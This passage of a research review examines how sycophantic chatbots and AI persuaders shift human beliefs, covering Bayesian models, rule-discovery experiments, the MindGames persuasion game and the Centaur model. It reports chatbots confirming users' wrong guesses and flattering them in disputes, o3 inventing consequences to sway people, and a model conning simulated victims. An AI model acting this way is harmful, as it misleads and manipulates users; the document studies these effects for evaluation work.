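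Researchers can't check the simulation's rates against either set of logs. Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusion, so their data can't be used to work out how many users of a given chatbot spiral, or whether warned users do so less often. Mehta and colleagues also caution that finding that one message predicts another is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies the chatbot's behaviour. They consider such an experiment unethical when it involves delusions. Researchers can still run one on harmless beliefs, such as a guess in a rule-discovery task.

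## A rule-discovery experiment that tested a Bayesian prediction

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) first derived how a sycophantic AI should affect a user who follows Bayes' rule. They then registered their predictions and tested them on 557 people with a number puzzle. Predicting results in advance is harder than explaining cases after the fact, which is what the simulated spirals did.

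The AI in their derivation is simpler than the simulated bot. It produces a random example as if the user's stated hypothesis were true, and doesn't search for the most convincing reply.

### Why the average belief stays put

One exchange has four steps.

1. The user has seen some evidence and gives each hypothesis h a probability, p(h).
2. She states one hypothesis, choosing each with probability p(h).
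3. The AI generates an example d from the hypothesis she stated.
4. She updates by Bayes' rule, as though d came from the real world.

Now average over everything she might say and every example she might get. The chance that she receives a particular example is

P(d) = sum of p(d | h) × p(h) over all hypotheses

Bayes' rule divides by this same sum, because it is also how likely she thought the example was. The two cancel:

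average new belief in h = sum over d of P(d) × [p(d | h) × p(h) ÷ P(d)] = p(h)

The last step works because the probabilities of all possible examples under h add up to 1. So the average belief across many users stays exactly the same.

Suppose each user has seen the sequence 2-4-6. She is 80% sure that the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and gives the other 20% to "any even numbers", which is the truth. Suppose also that a random example of the broad rule happens to rise by two 20% of the time. (It would really be much rarer.)

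The sycophantic AI sends a rising-by-two example to 84% of users, made up of the 80% who state the narrow rule and a fifth of the 20% who state the broad one. These users become 95% sure of the narrow rule. The other 16% see a sequence like 2-8-14 and drop the narrow rule. The average belief in the narrow rule therefore stays at 80% (0.84 × 95.2%). An unbiased AI would send a sequence like 2-8-14 to 80% of users, and the average belief in the narrow rule, which is wrong, would fall to 19%.

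If the conversations continue, nearly all users become certain of a rule. About 80% settle on the wrong one and 20% on the right one, in proportion to their first impressions.

The flat average depends on step 2. If users always stated their favourite hypothesis instead of sometimes voicing the other one, they would all receive rising-by-two examples. Their belief in the wrong rule would go from 80% to 95% after one example and 99% after two. People who are asked for their best guess may well behave like this, in which case the AI moves them away from the truth.

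This AI is also hard to detect. When the user follows step 2, she sees each kind of example exactly as often as she expected, so she would find nothing wrong by checking the examples alone. She would have to notice that the examples depend on what she says, perhaps by stating a rule she doesn't believe.

### Three rounds with GPT-5.1

The puzzle comes from a 1960 study by the psychologist Peter Wason, which *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes. In the study, 29 participants looked for a hidden rule by proposing number triples and giving a reason for each. The rule was "increasing numbers", but people mostly proposed triples that fitted a narrower guess, so they kept being told that their triples fitted the rule.

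Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even" and had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supply the sequences. Everyone started with 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, so they saw only two new sequences before their final answer. They couldn't propose their own sequences, which makes the task less like real chatbot use but separates the effect of the AI's choice of evidence from people's own habit of looking for confirmation.

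| Condition | What the AI did | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | Sent random even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the participant said | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Sent even numbers that broke the stated rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Sent even numbers that fitted the stated rule | 8.4% |
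| Default | Ran the task with no instructions about how to choose sequences | 5.9% |

All the registered predictions about confidence held. Average confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming AI and 5.4 points with the default one, and fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming one. Among people who never found the rule, it rose by 10.5 points with the confirming AI and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one.

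The predictions about discovery were less well supported. Discovery rates differed across the five conditions, but the predicted gap between the confirming AI (8.4%) and the disconfirming AI (14.1%) was not statistically significant (p = .143). The default AI did worse than the disconfirming one on the registered one-sided test (p = .043), which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction, but the ordinary 95% interval for that gap just includes zero.

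Batista and Griffiths conclude that an ordinary chatbot behaves like one told to confirm the user's guess. An extra test found the two conditions' discovery rates equivalent, but it counted any difference under 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, and that margin is about twice the default AI's discovery rate. The similarity in confidence is better evidence for their conclusion. An evaluator could settle the question without any participants by counting how often the default AI's sequences fitted the stated rule.

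The most impressive result, which was not preregistered, is that people who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people with the default AI. This comparison is also the closest to the derivation, which compares examples drawn from the user's hypothesis with examples drawn from the truth. The equations don't include an AI that deliberately contradicts the user. Disconfirming sequences may have helped less than random ones because they let people revise their hypotheses in small steps. For example, someone who gives up "rising by two" after seeing 2-8-14 can still believe the rule is evenly spaced even numbers.

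### Could something else explain the results?

In the random condition, 16.1% of participants dropped out without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming condition. People baffled by the random numbers may have left, which would make the remaining group look better at the puzzle. Batista and Griffiths had planned to exclude incomplete cases, but to reduce this problem they instead recovered partial answers where they could.

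The missing ratings can't account for the main gap. If the 16.1% with missing ratings had also given no final rule, and would all have failed, the discovery rate with random sequences would still be about 25%. Confidence in that condition fell by 56.8 points on average, and the fall would still be about 48 points if everyone with a missing rating had not changed at all.

That fall in confidence is also a problem for the model. In the worked example, a Bayesian who sees 2-8-14 moves all her confidence to the true rule and ends up surer than she began. Most of the actual participants who saw random sequences lost confidence in their first guess without finding the right rule. In the derivation, unbiased evidence eventually leads to the truth, but the median participant spent 5.4 minutes on the whole study, and two sequences are far too few for that long-run result to apply.

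The choice of rule also helped the prediction. *Failing to Falsify* notes that looking for examples that fit your guess can expose a mistake when the true rule is narrower than the guess. Suppose the rule had been "even numbers rising by two" and a participant had guessed "even numbers". An AI whose sequences had to fit both could send only ones like 8-10-12, and the participant would probably have spotted the pattern.

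A simpler possibility is that people kept one guess until an example contradicted it, then tried another, and felt a little surer each time an example fit. Someone doing this would also grow confident with the confirming AI and lose confidence with random numbers. *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, a study of how adults and preschoolers learn about causes, shows that a procedure of roughly this kind can approximate Bayesian inference. *Humans combine value learning and hypothesis testing strategically* describes both kinds of learner for a game with rewards, with a Bayesian learner that spreads belief over as many as 63 hypotheses and a serial tester that holds one at a time.

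Batista and Griffiths report no comparison with a rival model. The order of their conditions doesn't distinguish the Bayesian from the simple guesser, but the size of the changes in confidence could. Three different even numbers in random order have a one in six chance of rising and a one in three chance of ending with the largest. So after each example that fits, a Bayesian who suspects "even numbers in rising order" should multiply the odds of that rule over "any even numbers" by six, and one who suspects "even numbers with the largest last" should multiply them by three. The simple guesser has no reason to gain more confidence in one case than in the other.

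Critics have long made this complaint about Bayesian modelling in general. Hahn (2014), in *The Bayesian boom*, reviews their arguments that Bayesian models rarely predict better than simpler ones and can be adjusted to fit almost any result. She replies that the fault lies with particular models, and that Bayesian work on logical reasoning moved the field from loose descriptions of effects towards numerical predictions. Bayesian work on the number puzzle has not yet done this.

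### When the AI also knows something

A chatbot that only echoes the user's hypothesis is an extreme case, because real chatbots also bring up things the user hadn't thought of. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested the combined effect of the two on 1,510 US adults and 30 tasks, such as investing money or deciding how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI for a few minutes or went straight to their decision.

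The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning. But it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by about a fifth (0.22 standard deviations). It also made answers more accurate on tasks that had a right answer. A version prompted to be more sycophantic, with 77% of its considerations supporting the user's leaning, did not significantly change the gap.

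This result is consistent with the number puzzle because the two experiments have different comparison groups. Batista and Griffiths had no group without an AI. Suppose the AI in the worked example draws half its examples from the user's rule and half from the true one. Average belief in the wrong rule then falls from 80% to about 50%, which is much better than with no conversation, though still much worse than the 19% with an unbiased AI. As the AI's sycophancy increases, the benefit of the conversation shrinks towards zero, which is roughly what Conlon and Schwardmann found.

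I would give that match little weight if it were the only evidence, because it came after the result and many of the tasks have no true answer to converge on.

Another detail supports the model more directly. The more sycophantic version raised people's certainty more than the ordinary one did, but tended to reduce their errors less.

The evidence also suggests that the harm comes from the selection of evidence, as it does in the model. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices better than flattery did. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people, attributes the chatbots' effect on certainty to one-sided facts, and people's enjoyment of the conversations to validation.

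### Trust, apologies and friends

Like the simulated user, the user in the derivation can't enjoy anything. She also has no relationships and never changes her opinion of the AI, so the model can't represent several effects that other researchers have measured.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, 804 participants read about a dispute and imagined themselves in it. In the other, 800 discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. They also trusted the AI more, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher.

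A Bayesian model could explain some of this. If you trust the source, being told that you behaved well is evidence that you did, and someone who thinks she was right has less reason to apologise. Even the extra trust can be rational. Suppose a user is 80% sure she was right and thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be a perfect judge or to answer by coin flip. If it agrees with her, her belief that it is a perfect judge rises from 50% to 62%. But if she thinks the alternative is a flatterer that always agrees, the same reply lowers that belief to 44%. The rise in trust therefore suggests that many participants weren't seriously considering that the chatbot might be flattering them.

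The size of these effects is hard to interpret because the comparison chatbot in the live experiment was instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may come from people being scolded. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot instead. In a study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Neither outcome measures willingness to apologise, so both results can be right.

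The main experiment lasted three weeks and assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems. At the end, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Their preference for taking personal problems to friends and family rather than the AI was also 0.37 points weaker, but they spent no less time with other people.

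The sycophantic group did not feel significantly more certain of their views than the neutral group, although the Bayesian model predicts that they would. People's satisfaction with their friends, which the model leaves out, did change slightly. Ibrahim and colleagues link this change to how understood people felt by the AI compared with the humans in their lives. The link is statistical, since the experiment didn't vary that feeling separately, but the feeling is a candidate for what to add to the model.

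A model of people's preferences would need more than a simple taste for agreement. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Yet Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that people rated an accuracy-first chatbot as less respectful and less satisfying than an ordinary one, but rated openly sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. People seem to dislike being challenged more than they value extra flattery, so in the model, their approval would need to level off as sycophancy increases.

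### A direction without a size

The derivation implies that an evaluator should look at which evidence the AI selects, compare the AI with an unbiased source, and record confidence and accuracy separately, because they can move in opposite directions. The evaluator could also use the derivation to decide which chatbots to test on people first.

Batista and Griffiths's Bayesian model predicted which conditions would do better, but not how much harm to expect. Their equations don't determine whether the gap between random sequences and the default AI should be 2 points or 24. A company deciding whether to delay a release needs to know how large that gap is.

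When two effects compete, a prediction that ignores their sizes can get even the direction of the overall result wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict their results. Only about a tenth expected extra sycophancy to bring people closer together, so few had the direction of its effect backwards. But 82% expected the sycophantic chatbot to drive people further apart overall. It brought them closer together, because the information in its advice had a larger effect than the slant.

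Hahn describes experiments that suggest a way to predict the size of an effect. The researchers took every quantity in the Bayesian model from the task itself or from participants' own estimates, so they had nothing to adjust afterwards. In the number puzzle, researchers could ask people beforehand how likely they find each rule and how often it would produce a given sequence. The model would then have to predict a number for each person's confidence in round three before anyone had talked to the AI.

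## A persuasion game played against a rational program and against people

Batista and Griffiths still had to recruit people to find out how far a chatbot would mislead them. A stand-in for those people would have to respond to an AI's attempts to persuade it. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game in which an AI tries to persuade a simple rational program. Their follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), puts people in the program's role, so we can compare how the program and people respond to persuasion.

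The paper's question was whether a language model acting as the persuader can find out what someone believes and wants, and use this to plan how to change that person's choice. For an evaluation of AI influence, though, the target is more interesting than the persuader.

### How a round works

A persuader and a target exchange short messages about three proposals, such as three policies on AI. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't change each of three attributes, which in this example are the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The target likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each attribute. A proposal gains a point for every liked attribute it raises or disliked one it lowers, and loses a point for the reverse. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. When the program plays the target, it counts the other four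 as zero.

The payoffs in the round below are invented but follow the game's rules. The target likes all three attributes, and the persuader wants it to choose A. Brackets mark the effects the target can't see at the start.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Value at the start | Value after two facts | Value with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | (+1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | (+1) | (+1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
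| C | (−1) | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C. To win, the persuader has to reveal that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, while revealing nothing about B. If the persuader reveals everything, the target chooses B. Revealing only one of the two facts isn't enough either. For example, if the target learns only that A speeds up development, A and C tie at one point each, and the program breaks ties by staying with the option it preferred first.

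The program treats every statement about the proposals as true, and it reveals its own information and preferences only when asked. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorts each incoming message into facts and questions, and the program sends a scripted reply. Flattery, anecdotes and appeals to authority have no effect on it. Like the model of the investor choosing between two funds, the program has a utility function and a choice rule, and its choice rule has no randomness. Unlike that model, it has no prior about the effects hidden from it and doesn't model the persuader's motives.

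In revealed games, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes. In hidden games, the persuader has to ask. Someone who reveals facts at random rarely wins, because two of the nine facts are necessary and two others can spoil the plan. After n random picks, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

P(win) = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2 × (6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of never revealing a harmful fact, and the bracketed term is the chance that both useful facts are among the others. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six picks.

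### Three experiments

In the first experiment, the program was the target, and the persuaders were o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, and 124 people whose games came from the earlier study. In the second, people played the target. The researchers told them which attributes to like and dislike, and offered them a dollar for each game in which they picked the best proposal. In the third, the targets used their own values, which the researchers had collected in a survey beforehand.

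| Target | Game | o3 succeeded | Human persuaders succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational program | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 revealed too many facts and asked too few questions. In an average hidden game, it revealed 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions, while human persuaders revealed 2.5 and asked 6.1. Against people with assigned values, o3 asked only about one question in every two or three hidden games, but still won half of those games.

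An evaluator who tested persuaders only against the program would have got the ranking wrong. Hidden games are the closer match to a chatbot meeting a stranger, and in hidden games against the program, o3 looks like a much weaker persuader than an ordinary person. Against people, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders. Its lead was statistically significant for revealed games in both experiments with people, but not for hidden games in either.

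### The same conversations, replayed

The persuaders may have behaved differently with people than with the program, so a difference in success rates can't be attributed to the target alone. Moore and colleagues therefore took the conversations from the second experiment and worked out what the program would have chosen given the same facts.

In hidden games, o3 persuaded people in 22 of 43 games (51%), while the same conversations would have persuaded the program in one (2%). Human persuaders convinced people 34% of the time and would have convinced the program 2% of the time. In revealed games, o3 persuaded people 66% of the time and would have persuaded the program 17% of the time. For human persuaders, those figures were 35% and zero.

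The replay somewhat understates how often persuaders would win against the program, because a persuader who hears "okay, B it is" has no reason to go on and reveal the fact that the program would still have needed. This helps explain why human persuaders won 29% of their hidden games against the live program but only 2% in the replay. GPT-4o also overlooks some facts. In a hand check of 74 messages, it missed 8 of the 34 that revealed something. If it missed each necessary fact about a quarter of the time, and the replay used the same labels, the true figure for o3 would be nearer 4% than 2%, still far below 51%.

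### Agreement on choices and agreement on influence

Across all the games in the second experiment, the program and the people made the same final choice 61% of the time. That rate is compatible with missing almost all of the influence, even though it sounds fair for a choice among three options, because the direction of the errors matters more than the individual errors.

Let a be the share of games in which the persuader wins over the person but not the program, and b the share in which the persuader wins over the program but not the person. Leaving aside disagreements that don't involve the persuader's proposal,

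disagreement on choices = a + b

underestimate of influence = a − b

If a and b are both 20%, the model gets 40% of choices wrong but estimates total influence correctly, because the errors cancel. If a is 40% and b is zero, it still gets 40% of choices wrong, but it underestimates total influence by 40 percentage points.

MindGames is very close to the second case. Across the hidden and revealed games for both kinds of persuader, people chose the persuader's proposal in about 82 of 184 games (45%), and the program would have done so in about 8 (4%). The underestimate is therefore about 40 points, and the disagreement on choices is 39%. These figures don't match perfectly, probably because the published 61% agreement averages over participants rather than games, but they imply that b is close to zero. When the program and a person disagreed, the person had nearly always moved to the persuader's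 proposal and the program had not.

Much of the 61% agreement was also easy to reach. The researchers kept only the games in which the person first chose the best option on the facts available, so the person and the program started with the same choice. If the persuader then failed, they usually still matched. A program that ignored every message and kept its first choice could have matched people in up to 55% of games, yet it would have measured no influence.

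They dropped the games in which a person's first choice differed from the program's. The choices matched in only 184 of the 366 completed games (50%) in the second experiment, and in 146 of 370 (39%) in the third, where people used their own values. Guessing among three proposals would match 33% of the time, so the program, given people's own stated values, could barely predict what they would choose before anyone had tried to persuade them.

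### Why people moved and the program didn't

The second experiment gives good evidence that people's mistakes are not the main explanation. In 20% of games, the person and the program chose different proposals that were equally good on the facts revealed. In 19%, the person's choice was better than the program's once all the facts were counted, and in 0% the program's choice was better.

Random switching would also have led many people to choose the third proposal, but hardly any of the disagreements involved that choice. People did not do very well either. Targets could earn a dollar each time they chose the best proposal, but their average bonus was nine cents, which suggests that persuaders usually managed to hide the best proposal.

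The program's rule for ties explains about half of the disagreement, namely the 20% of games in which the choices were equally good. In the invented round, suppose the persuader reveals only that A speeds up development. A person who sees A and C tied at one point each may well switch to A to be agreeable, since there appears to be nothing to lose. The program stays with C. A Boltzmann choice rule would behave much more like the person. With beta = 3, revealing that single fact raises the chance of choosing A from 5% to 49%. But ties can't explain the whole gap. If the program had made the same choice as people in only those 20% of games, persuaders would have succeeded with it in about 24% of all games, still about half the rate for people.

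The same invented round shows how a person can end up better off than the program. With all the facts, A is worth one point and C is worth nothing, so switching to A to be agreeable was a good move. Moore and colleagues report that some of their games had an option that was better for both players than the target's first choice. In such a game, trusting the persuader a little helps the target. It would not help a user dealing with an AI whose aims conflict with theirs, so the "never worse" result depends on these payoffs as much as on how people behave.

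People also volunteer information. A human target might ask which option does most for the environment, revealing what she cares about before o3 asks. This probably explains how o3 could do well in hidden games while asking almost nothing. But Moore and colleagues point out that it can't explain the replay. If o3 had used what people volunteered to pick the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the program too.

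Some of the remaining gap must come from people responding to things the program can't represent. In one game about school lunches, a participant said that proposal A helped animals and kept student choice high. o3 replied that too many options lead children to pick less healthy food and throw more of it away, and the participant began to change their mind. The rules specify only whether each proposal raises or lowers an attribute. o3 had made up the consequences, which the program has no way to represent, and used them to turn an attribute that counted in A's favour into a drawback.

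The results give no support to the idea that o3 won by giving people more text and more facts. o3 wrote messages almost three times as long as those of human persuaders and revealed more facts. But in the second experiment, after accounting for who the persuader was, longer messages were associated with less success, and the number of facts made no clear difference. This is only a correlation, since a persuader may write more when the target resists.

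The gap was even wider when people used their own values. Over hidden and revealed games together, o3 persuaded people 66% of the time and would have persuaded the program 12% of the time. Moore and colleagues suggest that persuaders changed how much people cared about each attribute. That is plausible, but the program represented people's values crudely. It treated "increased a lot" and "increased" as the same answer and gave every attribute equal weight. One participant told o3 that the health of the oceans was "the most important thing", but in the program, a gain in jobs would have cancelled out a loss to the oceans. A persuader who only found out her real priorities would therefore appear to have changed them.

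### How firm the numbers are

The exclusions leave small groups of games. In the second experiment, the researchers dropped 182 of 413 games because the target's first choice wasn't the best one, and another 47 because they were unfinished. In the third, they dropped 224 of 422 games for imperfect first choices and 52 because they were unfinished. The most striking result in the table, o3's 94%, is 17 out of 18 games, with a plausible range of about 74% to 99%. When the researchers restored the games with imperfect first choices, o3 still did significantly better than human persuaders in revealed games in both experiments, but the advantage it gained from seeing people's values was no longer significant in the third.

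The study also had no control group of people who chatted without anyone trying to persuade them. Some targets would probably have changed their minds anyway, especially those whose first choice was a lucky guess. The replay would count each such change as influence that the program missed.

The persuader, o3, is an old model by now, and its 6% against the program doesn't necessarily reflect a lasting limit. Even o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, went from winning about 20% of hidden games to 80% in a version that made it choose between asking and telling on each turn, though this was a sample of only 20 games. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested newer models on a related skill. The models had to give simulated characters particular true or false beliefs by moving the characters and objects between rooms. GPT-5 succeeded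 on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. The characters never speak, so this doesn't show whether GPT-5 would ask a stranger the right questions, but a newer model could well do better than o3 against the MindGames program.

If so, the program's scores would rise for a reason that has little to do with danger to people. The program rewards careful questioning, but o3 persuaded people without it.

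### What a better target would need

Some repairs are easy. A Boltzmann choice rule would handle ties, and unequal weights would let one attribute matter more than another. The target should also have expectations about effects it hasn't been given information on, since people don't treat an unknown effect as zero. It would be harder to add trust in the persuader, greater attention to some messages than others, and values that can change during the conversation.

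Each addition gives the modeller another number to adjust, but new versions of the game could measure these numbers separately. Using payoffs that never produce a tie would show how much of the influence depends on ties. Having the persuader recommend a proposal without giving any facts would show how much weight people give to the recommendation itself. Repeating the survey of values after the conversation would show whether people's values had changed.

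Economists and psychologists already have equations for some of these departures from the rational program. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, collect several. One family pulls the Bayesian answer back towards what the person already believed, either by a fixed fraction or by an amount that depends on how unwelcome the news is. Another, from the economist David Grether, changes the weight of the prior and of the evidence:

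new odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

When α and β both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule, which took the investor's belief in the risky fund from 40% to 67%. If she underreacts to evidence, with β = 0.5, she reaches only 54%. If she overreacts, with β = 2, she reaches 86%.

Cheng and colleagues fitted Grether's equation to 56,623 cases from 446 sessions of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. For each session they estimated α, β and how sure the court had to be before it convicted. They gave the fitted numbers to language models as instructions and compared the models' verdicts with the real ones in ten sessions. GPT-5.4 matched 78% of the real verdicts when its instructions used the equation and 74% when they described the same kind of decision-maker in words.

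This is weaker evidence than it looks. As they describe the procedure, the numbers came from the same sessions used for the test. An AI model also extracted both the verdict and the strength of the evidence from each case, so the verdict could have influenced its rating of the evidence. Matching verdicts is also, again, only agreement on choices. Nobody recorded what the jurors believed before hearing a witness, so we can't tell from the court records how far any piece of testimony moved them.

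In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people how much they agreed with a claim after every message from GPT-5. In the 84 conversations they sorted by pattern, about half of the people hardly changed how much they agreed. The rest changed a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back. The MindGames program resembles the first group, and a model fitted to the average would resemble neither group.

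They also built an explicit target that can respond to ordinary argument. For the claim that social media make people stupid, it assigns a probability to the claim and to a few supporting beliefs, such as that short videos damage attention. A language model splits each message into points, identifies which beliefs each point bears on, and rates how strongly it does so and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority. Fixed equations then nudge the probabilities, moving them further if the target is the type that responds to that style. This target could at least respond to o3's story about wasted school lunches.

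To test the target, the researchers asked 76 people about a single claim and its supporting beliefs, before and after a conversation. They then ran the target from similar starting beliefs and compared its final beliefs with theirs. Its average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.143. Two targets made from language models without the belief equations had errors of about 0.145, and predicting each person's final beliefs from those of someone with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.151. The researchers treat these differences as a pilot result, and the differences are too small to show that the explicit beliefs helped.

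A second test separated the targets more clearly. One persuader only repeated that the claim was true or false. It ranked last of six against the explicit target, but first or second against the other two targets. This favours the explicit target only if repetition doesn't persuade real people, which the researchers assumed but did not test.

The explicit target also leaves out the trust that builds up in a relationship, threats to a person's identity, and persuasion through surface cues such as confidence. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) does study mathematical models of trust, in which a listener revises her belief in a claim and her opinion of its source together. The results come from simulated listeners, and von Sydow and colleagues find them hard to interpret.

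Until someone fits a model of belief revision to measured changes in people's beliefs, the choice of equation can determine whether an AI looks dangerous. In a test by Cheng and colleagues, one AI plays a con artist and another plays the victim, with instructions to revise its beliefs by a given rule. Claude Sonnet 4 posed little risk to victims who followed Bayes' rule, but it often conned those who followed other rules, especially Grether's equation. A company that tested it only on victims who followed Bayes' rule would have concluded that it posed little risk.

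## Centaur and simulated users: rival ways to predict people

A company can simulate people without writing equations about belief. It can train a language model on records of what people did in experiments, or tell an ordinary language model to play a customer or a voter. Both methods can handle free text, which the MindGames program could not. Developers already test AI agents on language models that play customers. If these methods predict people well enough, evaluators have little reason to use explicit models.

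### Ten million choices

The best-known model trained on experiments is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, using data from 160 psychology experiments. Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making, such as choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. The dataset, Psych-101, covers 60,092 people and about 10.7 million choices, and presents each participant's session as text, with the instructions followed by every choice in order. The researchers left the original network unchanged and trained a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of its size, to predict each participant's next choice.

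Centaur was trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. At each step, the model's input is everything the participant has seen and done so far, and its output is a probability for each option. Its score is the average of −log(probability of the option the person chose). The table shows these averages converted back into typical probabilities (geometric means), so higher is better. Centaur is compared with Llama without the extra training and, for each task, with a cognitive model from the psychological literature.

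| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot-machine task with a third machine added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a domain absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the familiar experiments. With three machines, the cognitive model scored barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

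But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the cognitive models. Binz and colleagues gave each one a single set of constants for all participants, while Centaur could read a participant's earlier choices and adapt to that person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) that psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately.

Using a participant's past choices can substantially improve predictions without a better account of why people take risks. In an invented example, half the participants take the risky option 90% of the time, and the other half take it 10% of the time. A model with one shared constant gives every choice a probability of 50%. A predictor that uses each participant's history to identify their group reaches a typical probability of 72%.

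### How much is there to predict?

No model could score 100%, because people answer the same question differently. If 70% of people pick option A in some problem, a predictor that knows only the problem can be right at most 70% of the time. This limit is called the noise ceiling. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* estimates it from how much people disagree about the emotion on the same face. *Implicit racial biases are lower in more populous, more diverse and less segregated US cities* instead splits the participants into random halves many times and checks how well the two halves' results match.

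The economists Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan turned this idea into a score called completeness, the share of the attainable improvement that a model achieves:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the model) ÷ (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error)

If a naive rule has an error of 0.25, the model 0.15 and the best possible predictor 0.10, the model achieves 0.10 of the possible 0.15 reduction in error, so its completeness is 67%.

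The lowest achievable error depends on what information the predictor has. Binz and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling for two experiments, one on gambles and one on taking money now or later. Centaur exceeded both ceilings because the estimates treated each choice as separate, while Centaur also used the person's other choices. When Centaur had to predict each choice on its own, it only matched the cognitive models, at roughly half of the ceiling, so its whole advantage in these two experiments came from using the other choices.

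Evaluators must choose the naive rule just as carefully, especially when studying influence. Suppose opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points before a conversation with an AI. The conversation moves people by 10 points on average, and individual changes vary unpredictably around that average with a standard deviation of 10 points. Guessing the average final opinion for everyone gives a mean squared error of 725. Guessing that each person keeps their original opinion gives 200, and adding 10 points to each original opinion gives 100, the lowest error achievable. If the naive rule is to guess the average final opinion, guessing that nobody changes has a completeness of 84%, even though it implies that the AI has no influence. Evaluators should instead use "nobody changes" as the naive rule, so that completeness measures only how well a model predicts change.

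### What Centaur relies on

Centaur's critics also focus mainly on the role of earlier choices. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur beat cognitive models even when the prompt contained no psychological task. On other tasks, Centaur did worse than the cognitive models once the researchers removed the record of earlier choices.

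Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. In one condition they deleted the instructions and kept the running description of the session. In another they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted people better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the sequence of key presses, it still outperformed them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues and doesn't understand the tasks.

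The test with the false order is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems. The transcript below the order still showed a participant who pressed other keys, so a good predictor of that participant should have ignored the order. Centaur also did significantly better with the original instructions on every task, so it was making some use of them. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that the critique doesn't refute the broader programme but does shift the burden of proof.

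Evaluators face the same problem as in MindGames, where it was possible to agree on choices and still miss most of the influence. A stand-in that gets most of its accuracy from a person's earlier choices could predict well after both a persuasive message and a neutral one, yet underestimate the difference in their effects. Good average scores on Psych-101 can't rule this out.

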